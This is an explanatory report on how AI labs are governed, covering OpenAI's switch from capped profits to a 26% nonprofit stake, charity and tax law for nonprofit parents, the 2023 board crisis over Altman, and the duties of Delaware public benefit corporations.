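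### Did the nonprofit give up more than it received?

In exchange for its old rights, the nonprofit received 26% of the common stock, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares under certain conditions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this with the old terms, under which the nonprofit reportedly had about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps.

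A simplified model shows when each arrangement pays more. Let *V* be everything that the business ever pays out, and let *C* be the sum of everybody's capped claims. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets nothing until *V* reaches *C*, and then gets *V* − *C*. With a plain 26% stake, it gets 0.26*V*. The caps are therefore worth more to the nonprofit when:

*V* − *C* > 0.26*V*, or *V* > *C*/0.74

The business has to pay out about 35% more than the total capped claims. OpenAI has not disclosed *C*, so the following table uses an invented figure of $500 billion:

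| Total payouts (*V*) | Excess under the caps | Plain 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | $0 | $65 billion |
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The stake is worth more to the nonprofit than the caps if OpenAI is moderately successful, but the caps are worth far more if it becomes enormously profitable. The nonprofit can also sell some of its stock early, whereas it would receive profits above the caps only after OpenAI had paid everyone else.

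This model leaves out the nonprofit's small ordinary stake under the old structure. If the nonprofit held $10 billion of the $500 billion in capped claims, the break-even point would fall only slightly, from $676 billion to $662 billion.

The warrant counts in favour of the new arrangement. It gives the nonprofit an undisclosed number of additional shares if the stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take OpenAI's value from about $500 billion to $5 trillion. But in the table's last row, the nonprofit would need 90% of the company to match the excess it would have received under the caps, and no plausible warrant would give it that much.

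Later fundraising affects both sides of the comparison. If OpenAI issues enough stock to dilute its existing holders by a fifth, the nonprofit's 26% becomes 20.8%. Under the old structure, raising $10 billion with a cap of ten times the investment would have added $100 billion to *C*.

The undisclosed caps are the most serious gap, because they could reverse the result. If all the claims in the example grew by 20% a year with no payouts until then, *C* would reach $3.1 trillion after ten years. Payouts of $5 trillion would then leave the nonprofit an excess of $1.9 trillion, still more than the $1.3 trillion from a 26% stake. After 15 years, *C* would be $7.7 trillion, and the same payouts would leave no excess. Not For Private Gain argues that the new package is unlikely to match the expected value of the old one, but nobody outside OpenAI can make that comparison with much confidence.

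Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed, since the stock has to rise tenfold by a deadline. The concern is reasonable, but the old structure also gave the nonprofit a financial reason to want rapid growth, because it would collect money only above a high threshold. That reason is stronger if the threshold rises every year.

### Arguments over the cap

The main argument for a cap is that an AI company might earn more than any business in history, and its investors should not receive all of those earnings. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman making this case in 2020. He said that if OpenAI succeeded, it might capture "all future value in the universe", and that it would not be acceptable for one group of investors to have that. A cap addresses this possibility while requiring investors to give up only returns beyond an already very large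 gain.

Critics said from the start that a cap of 100 times was too high to matter. TechCrunch suggested in 2019 that 10 or 20 times might have achieved many of the same goals, and Feldman and colleagues quote the Observer's view that the cap "might as well not exist". Musk argued in court that a company with a "super high" cap is really a for-profit, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk spars with OpenAI attorney in trial over company's evolution* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late. The verdict therefore gives little guidance on how high a cap can be before it becomes meaningless.

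OpenAI argued that the multiple matched the risk. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said much the same about the $92 billion, telling Musk's lawyer that the return could just as easily have been zero. OpenAI's valuation, which reached $852 billion in March 2026, also weakens the claim that the cap could never limit returns. Suppose an early investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $3 billion (an illustrative figure) and later fundraising diluted the stake by half. At the March 2026 valuation, the stake would be worth 142 times what the investor paid. If the investor were actually paid that much, a fixed cap of 100 times would take away nearly 30% of it.

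The opposite objection is that the cap drove investors away. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the structure did not offer ordinary equity. Feldman and colleagues cite a report that money invested in the October 2024 round, which valued OpenAI at $157 billion, would turn into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

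This evidence deserves some weight, but OpenAI gave it while arguing for the change. In the same letter, OpenAI also credits the capped structure with attracting the money it needed after 2019. Investors may have objected to the nonprofit's control, or to the complexity of the arrangement, as much as to the cap.

Profit caps can be too high to matter for some investors and too low for others. Ignoring dilution, someone who invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion with a cap of 100 times would reach it only when the company was worth $15.7 trillion. With a cap of seven times, the figure would be $1.1 trillion, which an optimistic investor in 2024 could easily have expected OpenAI to pass. The early investors had generous caps and the later ones probably had much tighter ones, so it makes sense that the pressure to remove the caps came from new investors.

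Altman gave a different reason in OpenAI (2025), writing that the capped structure made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. This argument has some merit, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a competitor will want a good reason to accept a cap. But if competition keeps each company's profits modest, the caps would rarely have reduced investors' returns, and removing them would have gained investors little beyond simplicity. Removing the caps matters most if one company does come to dominate, which is what worried Altman in 2020.

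## What a nonprofit parent is bound to do

The contracts that put OpenAI's investors second left a nonprofit in charge. A nonprofit corporation may not distribute its profits to the people who run it, or to anyone else with a private claim on it. It can earn a profit, own a business worth billions of dollars and pay its chief executive a market salary. But it has no stockholders, and whatever remains after expenses must go towards its purpose.

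A nonprofit has no stockholders, so by default nobody outside the organisation elects its board. In Delaware, as Aprill and colleagues explain, a charity's directors are often the only people with a vote, so the board picks its own successors. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a shared purpose can help keep managers from serving themselves, as stockholders do elsewhere. Where it fails to, only the law and their fellow directors restrain the directors.

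### The purpose and the directors' duty to it

A charity's certificate of incorporation states its purpose, and the charity may use its assets only for that purpose. OpenAI's original certificate, from 2015, committed it to AI research that would benefit the public and to open-sourcing its technology "when applicable". The later version that ProMarket quotes has no mention of open source. Its purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Under this version, OpenAI may work on developing the technology safely but does not have to.

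A board can therefore rewrite the purpose, but it typically has to notify the state's charity regulators, and assets the charity already holds must stay in charitable use. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes a different change, to the mission statement on OpenAI's tax return for 2024. That deletion may reflect the company's priorities, but it has little legal force because the certificate, not the tax return, binds the directors.

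Directors of a Delaware charity owe much the same duties of care and loyalty as other Delaware directors, but they owe them to the charity and its purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit as a paid expert for Musk's lawyers. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer said a nonprofit board's job is to oversee the officers, and he thought it appropriate for a board to dismiss a chief executive who was not advancing the mission.

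This duty settles whose interests count but gives directors little guidance about what to do. A director can justify delaying a model on public safety grounds alone, or can argue for releasing it on schedule because people benefit from using it or because the revenue pays for research. The business judgment rule would probably protect either decision.

### The tax rules on private gain

OpenAI's nonprofit is exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and the exemption comes with prohibitions on private inurement and private benefit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026) explains the difference. Private inurement means that the charity's earnings or assets go to insiders, such as its directors and officers, and the statute allows none. Private benefit covers gains to anyone, insider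 or not, but the tax authorities tolerate a benefit that is incidental to the charity's work.

A charity that breaks either rule can lose its exemption. Because that penalty is so drastic, Congress added a tax in 1996 on the insider who profits. Suppose a public charity sells shares worth $10 million to its chief executive for $6 million. The chief executive owes 25% of the $4 million difference, or $1 million, and another $8 million if he or she does not correct the deal in time. A director who knowingly approved the sale owes 10% of the difference, capped at $20,000 per transaction, so the tax does little to deter a director voting on a deal worth billions.

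The prohibitions do not stop a charity's subsidiary from making its investors and employees rich. Investors and employees receive their returns from the business in exchange for money or work, and the charity keeps its own earnings. The arrangement becomes a problem if the charity gives up more than it gets back.

Schizer testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value without properly evaluating what it received, both when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and when OpenAI restructured in 2025. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that it could have had more money. His argument is legally stronger, since a charity that sells too cheaply has lost assets however rich it remains. But his opinion relied on facts that Musk's side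 still had to prove, and the jury never ruled on them, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What a charity may own or sell

Under federal tax law, a charity can sell its assets at fair market value if the proceeds stay in charitable use. The tax authorities generally do not object if the money goes to a different charitable purpose, so under federal tax law a charity that exists to keep AI safe could sell its business and fund hospitals. Federal law protects the value of a charity's assets much better than it protects control over a technology. State law, which attorneys general enforce, is stricter about the charity's particular purpose.

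Limits on what a charity may own depend on which of two types it is. Public charities draw support from many sources, and private foundations draw it from few. A private foundation faces three rules that would matter a great deal to OpenAI:

- It must pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year.
- It and its insiders together can generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock.
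- It generally cannot buy from insiders or sell to them, even at a fair price.

None of these rules applies to the OpenAI Foundation. Despite its name, it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. It received only $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), but Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* concludes that it still qualifies as a public charity.

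The difference is worth billions of dollars a year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that a tax filing put the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. A 5% rule would require it to pay out about $8.4 billion a year. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and in March 2026 pledged $1 billion over the following year. But nearly all of its wealth is stock in a private company, or rights to more of that stock, and it began 2025 with just $14 million on hand. The payout rule would force it to sell shares steadily, and the 20% limit would probably force it to sell part of its 26% stake as well.

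### Managing, appointing and holding shares

Charity law binds the nonprofit parent. How far the parent's duty extends to the business depends on whether the parent manages the business, appoints the business's board or only holds its shares.

A parent that manages the business makes the decisions itself or gives orders to those who do. OpenAI's nonprofit did this until October 2025, through the company that served as general partner and manager. The duty to the mission applied even to the release of a model, because the nonprofit's own directors made the final decision. Courts have viewed this arrangement favorably. In a 2003 case about St. David's, a hospital charity that had put its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company, a federal appeals court was willing to presume that a partnership serves the charity's purpose if the charity keeps control.

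A charity can also control just the part of a business that matters most to its mission. Aprill and colleagues describe a 2004 tax ruling about a university and a company that set up a joint business to train teachers by video. Each owned half and chose three of the six directors, but the university alone could approve the curriculum, materials and instructors. The ruling held that the business furthered the university's educational purpose. An AI lab could divide its powers the same way, with a charity deciding on model releases and a shared board deciding everything else.

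When a nonprofit parent's only power over a subsidiary is to appoint its directors, those directors still owe their duties to the subsidiary. This makes little practical difference if the charity owns the whole subsidiary, because the *Anadarko* rule requires the directors to serve the parent's interests, and a charity's interests are its purposes. If there are outside stockholders, the directors owe duties to them too, and the charity's purpose does not bind the directors unless the subsidiary's own certificate repeats it. The parent's directors must still use their power of appointment for the mission, and they may have to replace the subsidiary's board if it ignores the mission.

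A charity that only holds shares votes them like any other stockholder. Its duty covers how it votes, when it sells and what it does with the dividends, and the company has no duty to the charity's mission. The OpenAI Foundation would be in this position if it held only its 26% of the common stock, since the other stockholders could outvote it by nearly three to one. But it also holds a separate class of shares that gives it the power to choose the board.

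A large shareholding can be both an investment and a source of control. The Carlsberg Foundation has a controlling interest in the Danish brewer Carlsberg, so it can decide who sits on the board. But it pursues its charitable purpose by spending the dividends on scientific research, not through the beer. OpenAI's nonprofit needs more than dividends from its subsidiary, because its purpose concerns the subsidiary's product.

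### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board tested the strongest of these arrangements when it dismissed Sam Altman. The nonprofit's board had six members at the time. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had no stake in the business.

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He eventually took them to Toner. As Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial, Toner testified that a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour led to the dismissal, and not any single act. Events then moved quickly:

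- On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman.
- On 17 November, the board announced the decision. Its explanation was that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", a phrase that AI Productivity's *Murati's Deposition Fills In New Details on Altman's 2023 Firing* quotes. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.
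- By 20 November, the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. More than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to follow them, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.
- By 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

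The board's legal power to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, and Time noted that these directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on its members. The directors, not a court, reversed the dismissal.

OpenAI's directors gave way on Altman's dismissal because others could dismantle the business. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider of computing power under a 2019 agreement. Microsoft was now also offering to hire OpenAI's staff. Those employees had been about to sell some of their stakes at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI also pressed for Altman's return.

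If all the staff had left, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a business with hardly anyone to run it. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with the mission. Coming from an ordinary company's board, this would be close to an admission of disloyalty, but a charity's directors can defend it if they honestly believe that the charity's purpose requires it. They could also reasonably decide that a company without staff would do nothing for humanity, especially if its researchers continued their work at Microsoft.

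### Empty power, or power badly used?

Many observers concluded that formal control gives little power without money and staff. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the biggest threat to the missions of private AI companies may come from the groups around them rather than from traditional shareholders. Aprill and colleagues similarly wrote of the crisis that Altman seemed to have gathered so much power that he, rather than the board, was in charge.

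The nonprofit's finances fit this explanation. Its annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told WTOP News that tax forms capture OpenAI's charitable work poorly, but they do show how little the nonprofit could have done alone. Its directors were in charge of a business worth more than $80 billion but had no separate workforce and nowhere near enough money to hire one.

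Others blame the directors. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman testified they gave him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Altman is not a neutral witness, but the board's public statement gave no more detail. The directors could have said much more. Sutskever and Murati had supplied documents. McCauley later described resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders, and Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. The public and most of the staff heard almost none of this during the five days, so employees had to weigh their support for a popular chief executive against a decision the board had barely explained.

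The board had also not secured commitments from the people it depended on. Murati privately supported the dismissal while talking to Altman about his return. Fortune (2026) reported a text exchange from the trial in which Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

Rosie Campbell's testimony is the best evidence that a better plan might have worked. Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI and signed the letter demanding Altman's return. According to trial coverage on Sarkari Forms, she told the jury she signed only because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. If others reasoned the same way, some of those 750 signers acted more out of fear of a collapse than loyalty to Altman. The board could have kept some of them on its side with a credible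 successor and a proper explanation.

The board handled the dismissal badly, but better planning would not have removed the share sale or Microsoft's offer. Even a well-run dismissal would have needed the cooperation of people who had a lot of money at stake and owed no duty to the charity's purpose.

Nonprofit control can work. In Denmark, companies controlled by foundations make up more than 70% of the stock market's value, according to *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*. A profitable brewer can pay for its own growth, so its foundation rarely needs investors. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from outsiders every few years, and it paid its staff partly in stakes whose value depended on the next round of investment. Those two facts probably explain the board's weakness better than the nonprofit form does.

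People also often overestimate how much the crisis shows about safety decisions. Toner has denied that the board acted to slow down OpenAI's work. Dismissing a chief executive threatens the whole business at once, so a board that loses that fight might still be able to hold back a single model.

### Labs that are themselves nonprofits

A lab can avoid outside investors by remaining entirely nonprofit. The Allen Institute for AI, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle in 2014, publishes its OLMo language models together with their training data and code. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, partly so that it can act as a check on other systems. Because neither lab has stock, no stockholders can demand a release and no employees are waiting to sell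 shares.

Nonprofit status makes it harder to raise capital. A nonprofit can accept gifts and grants, borrow money and charge for its services, but it cannot sell a share of its future profits. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to a project led by the Allen Institute, a large award by academic standards. Soon afterwards SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI, more than 1,300 times LawZero's starting budget.

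Research outside industry had fallen behind before the recent boom. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a Stanford University count in which industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models of 2022. In 2021, Google spent about $1.5 billion on DeepMind, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI.

OpenAI's founders made the same choice in 2015. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that they believed a public charity would be the most effective way to pursue their mission, and the company says it later changed its structure because of competition from for-profit companies. A nonprofit lab that could not raise the money for a leading model could easily order the six-month delay, since it would not have $3 billion of revenue to lose. But the delay would protect the public less, because more capable models from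 other companies would already be in use.

### The delay under two kinds of parent

If the nonprofit manages the business, its board can order the delay solely for the public's benefit, as OpenAI's board could under the capped-profit structure. The directors should still consider the lost $3 billion, since revenue can serve the mission too. After November 2023, they would also have to consider whether the staff and the company's main suppliers would accept the delay. They probably would, because it would temporarily lower the value of employees' stakes without threatening to wipe them out, but they might not if the chief executive openly fought the decision.

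Some evidence from OpenAI supports this. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. But the public does not know how long those delays lasted or how much they cost, and both figures may have been much lower than six months and $3 billion.

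A parent that only appoints the subsidiary's directors cannot order the delay. It can ask for one, but the subsidiary's board must consider the request under its own duties. In an ordinary corporation with outside investors, the board would need a business reason to agree. If the board refuses, the parent can replace its members, perhaps within days, but the new directors will have the same duties. The parent therefore has the most influence before a dispute, when it can choose cautious directors.

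A nonprofit parent's power to replace the company's directors means little when the same people sit on both boards. By October 2026, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's assessment, so those nine would have to dismiss themselves. The October 2025 settlement partly addresses this problem by letting the Foundation's safety committee halt a release directly, a power described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Safety is the one subject on which the Foundation can manage the business itself rather than only appoint its directors.

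## What a public benefit corporation must balance

The law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public benefit the company has chosen. They can therefore delay a model without the business reason that a board answering to outside investors would normally need. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's for-profit business, are both PBCs under Delaware law. In most other respects a PBC is an ordinary corporation. It sells stock, its stockholders elect the board by default, and it may pay them its profits.

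Maryland passed the first statute for public benefit corporations in 2010 (Dammann 2024, *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*). Delaware followed in 2013, and more than 40 states now have a version of the form, usually called a "benefit corporation".

### The stated benefit

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than the stockholders as such. The statute's examples include artistic, medical, environmental and technological effects. The company chooses the benefit and how narrowly to word it.

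Lemonade, an insurer, committed itself to selling insurance with charitable giving as a core feature, and a stockholder could check whether it does. Veeva Systems, which makes software for drug companies, aims to make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs, which almost any successful software company could claim to do. Anthropic's stated benefit, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". A director could cite the word "responsible" to argue for caution, or the benefit to humanity to argue for releasing a model quickly.

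### Three interests and no weights

Besides the stated benefit, directors must weigh "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". For an AI lab, that could include people who have never used its products. Similarly, an insurer that is a public benefit corporation and gives generously to charity must still consider customers whose claims it handles badly.

The statute assigns no weights to the three interests. In the earlier example, a delay costs the lab $3 billion but removes a 1% chance of a huge accident, which avoids $10 billion of expected damage, most of it to outsiders. A PBC's board can record those figures in its minutes and rely on them openly, whereas an ordinary board could not safely give the damage to outsiders as its reason for waiting.

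The same board could also release the model. It might doubt the 1% estimate, or think that users would gain a great deal from having the model six months sooner. The statute doesn't require the board to give $10 billion of expected harm to the public more weight than $3 billion of lost revenue.

### How the statute protects directors

A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This kind of provision is called a safe harbour. Dammann finds its protection very similar to that of the business judgment rule, except that a generously worded test of reasonableness replaces the usual requirement of good faith.

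Two further rules protect directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest over balancing, so a director with $50 million of shares can vote on a delay that would lower the share price. Without a conflict, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty when a court decides whether the certificate shields a director from damages. A company can remove this second protection in its certificate, which would make the balancing duty considerably stronger.

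Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Dammann gives the example of a PBC whose stated benefit is economic development in a particular city. If the company ignores that aim, the city cannot sue, and only stockholders who own enough stock can.

### The first ruling on the duty

Delaware's PBC statute was almost 13 years old before a court ruled on what it requires of directors. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The company needed at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to comply with the terms of its debt and had failed to raise the money from new investors.

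Two of MPower's lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered it $20 million. They already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt, and they wanted the right to turn that debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last funding round in 2021. The conversion would raise the lenders' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. A committee of three disinterested directors hired its own advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote, but MPower never held one.

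In July 2026, Judge Nathan Cook dismissed a suit by a group of stockholders, *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price under the *Revlon* rule. Cook held that a PBC's directors have no such duty, because pursuing price alone would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether a court should still examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than an everyday decision, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balance was reasonable.

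The stockholders lost because they could not overcome the safe harbour. They conceded that the committee was disinterested. Cook reasoned that to show it was uninformed, they had to address all three interests, but their complaint covered only the search for a better price. He read the remaining condition, that a person of sound judgment could approve the decision, as a test for waste. A decision fails that test only if the company gets essentially nothing in return, and MPower had received a loan it badly needed.

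The ruling also protected the lenders. The statute treated the directors as having satisfied their duties, so the lenders could not have assisted a breach.

The decision shows how little evidence of balancing a board may need at the start of a lawsuit. The stockholders argued that the committee had not balanced anything, since there was no record that it had. Cook answered that they had raised the point too late and without supporting facts, and that they could have asked for MPower's internal records before suing. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) still advises boards to document their process. A plaintiff who had obtained the minutes and found no mention of students would have had a stronger case. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

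### Reports to stockholders

At least every two years, a Delaware PBC must give its stockholders a statement about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the objectives the board has chosen, the standards it has chosen to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and the board's own assessment of how well the company has done. The company does not have to publish the statement or use an outside standard unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

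Nevada's written rules are stricter than Delaware's. Like most states, Nevada largely follows a model law, which *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) compares with Delaware's statute. Under the model law, a company must aim for a "material positive impact on society and the environment", taken as a whole and measured against a third-party standard, so it cannot pursue only one narrow benefit. Its directors must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment. It must also post a report on its website every year. The model law requires companies to file the report with the state as well, but Nevada left that part out. Neither Nevada nor Delaware requires an audit.

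Few companies seem to have published the reports the law required. In July 2014, Murray looked for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, four states that required publication. Of these, 23 were no longer active, and only eight of the other 100 had a report. Murray tried to contact the 24 active companies that had no website, and the two that replied admitted they had not produced a report. Excluding the 22 that did not reply would raise the share with a report to only about 10%. One company explained that it was still in a pilot phase and had no revenue, but the law makes no exception for that.

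A larger study five years later, *Benefit Corporations* (Wilburn and Wilburn, 2019), examined 1,530 companies and found that most had published no report. Some of the published reports were excellent, but these came from companies that had worked on social responsibility before adopting the form or that held a private certificate. This suggests that the legal requirement itself had little effect. Even published reports may not be very informative. *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (Riso, 2025) notes that earlier research found ambiguous and inconsistent reporting.

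These figures probably describe tiny companies better than they describe a large AI lab. Many of the companies in the 2019 study had no website. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 benefit corporations from public records. More than 3,000 of them were in Colorado, but only about 1,000 of those were in good standing in April 2026. A company with thousands of employees and a legal department is much more likely to send its stockholders something every two years.

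It is harder to find out whether Delaware PBCs comply, because they are required to give their statements only to stockholders. The Grunin Center could not find a comprehensive public list of these companies. Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting* advises start-ups to keep their first reports simple and include only what compliance requires. This is sensible legal advice, but such reports will not tell stockholders very much.

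### The "B Corp" certificate

A benefit corporation is a legal form, while "B Corp" is a certification that B Lab, a private nonprofit, gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. People often confuse the two, but an ordinary corporation or an LLC can be a B Corp, and a Delaware PBC does not have to be one.

The certificate comes with an outside check that Delaware's statute lacks, but it does not change whom the directors must serve. B Lab can withdraw the certificate if a B Corp neglects the public, but it cannot remove a director or stop a product. B Lab campaigned for benefit corporation laws across the country, and one of its representatives told Murray in 2013 that Delaware's reporting rules were weaker than B Lab would have liked.

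### Entering and leaving the form

A new company becomes a PBC by including the required provisions in its original certificate of incorporation. An existing corporation becomes one by amending its certificate to add them, and a PBC stops being one by amending its certificate to remove them. The board must approve either amendment before the stockholders vote on it. A nonprofit without stock cannot become a PBC by merging with one.

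Delaware has made the stockholder vote to become a public benefit corporation much easier to win. In 2013, the change required approval from 90% of the outstanding stock, so anyone with slightly more than 10% could block it. The legislature lowered the requirement to two-thirds in 2015 and to an ordinary majority in July 2020. Stockholders who had not supported the change could once require the company to buy their shares at a fair price set by a court. Delaware ended that right for listed companies in 2015 and for the rest in 2020, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

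The 2020 amendments also made it easier for a company to stop being a public benefit corporation. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020), they cut the vote required to convert in either direction from two-thirds to a majority. The founders in the earlier example, who held 52.6% of the votes and a tenth of the economic rights, could now end the mandate if the board agreed, without any other stockholder's support. xAI, for example, gave up its benefit-corporation status before SpaceX bought it.

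By default, a company remains a public benefit corporation only as long as its board and the holders of most of the votes want it to. A company that wants its status to be more durable has to write a higher voting threshold into its certificate. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, called the form "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with goals beyond stockholder gains.

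Some listed PBCs have done this. Dammann found 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, starting with Laureate Education in 2017, all of them Delaware companies. Sixteen had at least one feature that signalled commitment: a higher voting threshold for giving up PBC status, shares with extra votes, or a B Corp certificate. Dammann takes this as evidence against the fear that companies adopt the form merely for show. But only the higher threshold directly protects the mandate. Shares with extra votes protect it if their holders care about it, and a company can let a certificate lapse.

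Veeva listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after investors had bought in. Lemonade and the eyewear company Warby Parker are also listed PBCs. All three are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI and have never faced a decision with stakes like those of releasing a powerful AI model. Axios suggests that PBC status could lead some investors to value Anthropic's stock less. If it does, they will have a financial reason to vote to give up PBC status.

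### Does the mandate compel anything?

Many descriptions of the public benefit corporation present it as a permission. The Philadelphia Inquirer, for instance, describes it as freeing directors to favour public goals even when that hurts profits. On this view, directors who do not want to put the public first can carry on as before. The argument depends on several claims about the statute, some stronger than others.

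The duty to balance binds directors even though the interests have no weights. Two boards could look at the same evidence, reach opposite decisions and both comply, but each must balance. The statute says that directors "shall" do so, and the law firm Wachtell Lipton writes that they "can and must" in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). A board that resolved to consider only profit would be breaking the law, even if a balancing board might have made each of the same decisions.

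The MPower ruling mostly supports the view that courts will accept any result, because almost no business decision is so bad that the company gets nothing for it. The requirement that directors be informed constrains them more. If a lab's directors refused to look at the safety staff's evidence, a stockholder could argue that the directors knew nothing about the people the model might harm and had lost the safe harbour. Cook thought it conceivable that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance had acted in bad faith, but added that the statute may still protect them from damages if they had no conflict of interest. That protection covers only damages, so it should not prevent a court from ordering a board to reconsider.

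The claim that nobody will enforce the duty is stronger. The public cannot sue, and most stockholders have little reason to go to court to make their company earn less. Dammann points out that neglecting the public often costs stockholders nothing, so there may be no loss for a court to compensate. The main exception would be a large stockholder with its own mission, such as a nonprofit parent.

In a PBC with ordinary voting rights, stockholders can replace directors who they think give the public benefit too much weight, and can vote to remove the mandate once they have a board that agrees. This is much harder if a special class of shares elects most of the board, so a PBC's mandate may depend more on its share structure than on the statute.

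Directors must therefore find out how a decision affects the public and give those effects some consideration. Once they have, they are free to choose profit. So the critics are right about outcomes, but they tend to underrate the value of making a board look at evidence it would rather ignore.

### Why permission matters in a takeover

Permission to consider the public matters much more when somebody offers to buy the company than in other decisions, where an ordinary board can usually find a business reason for being cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain this in an Associated Press report on Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, published in La Nación as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, Gadinis said, refusing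 his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders because it was so far above their advisers' estimate of the company's value. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors could also have considered the effect on its users.

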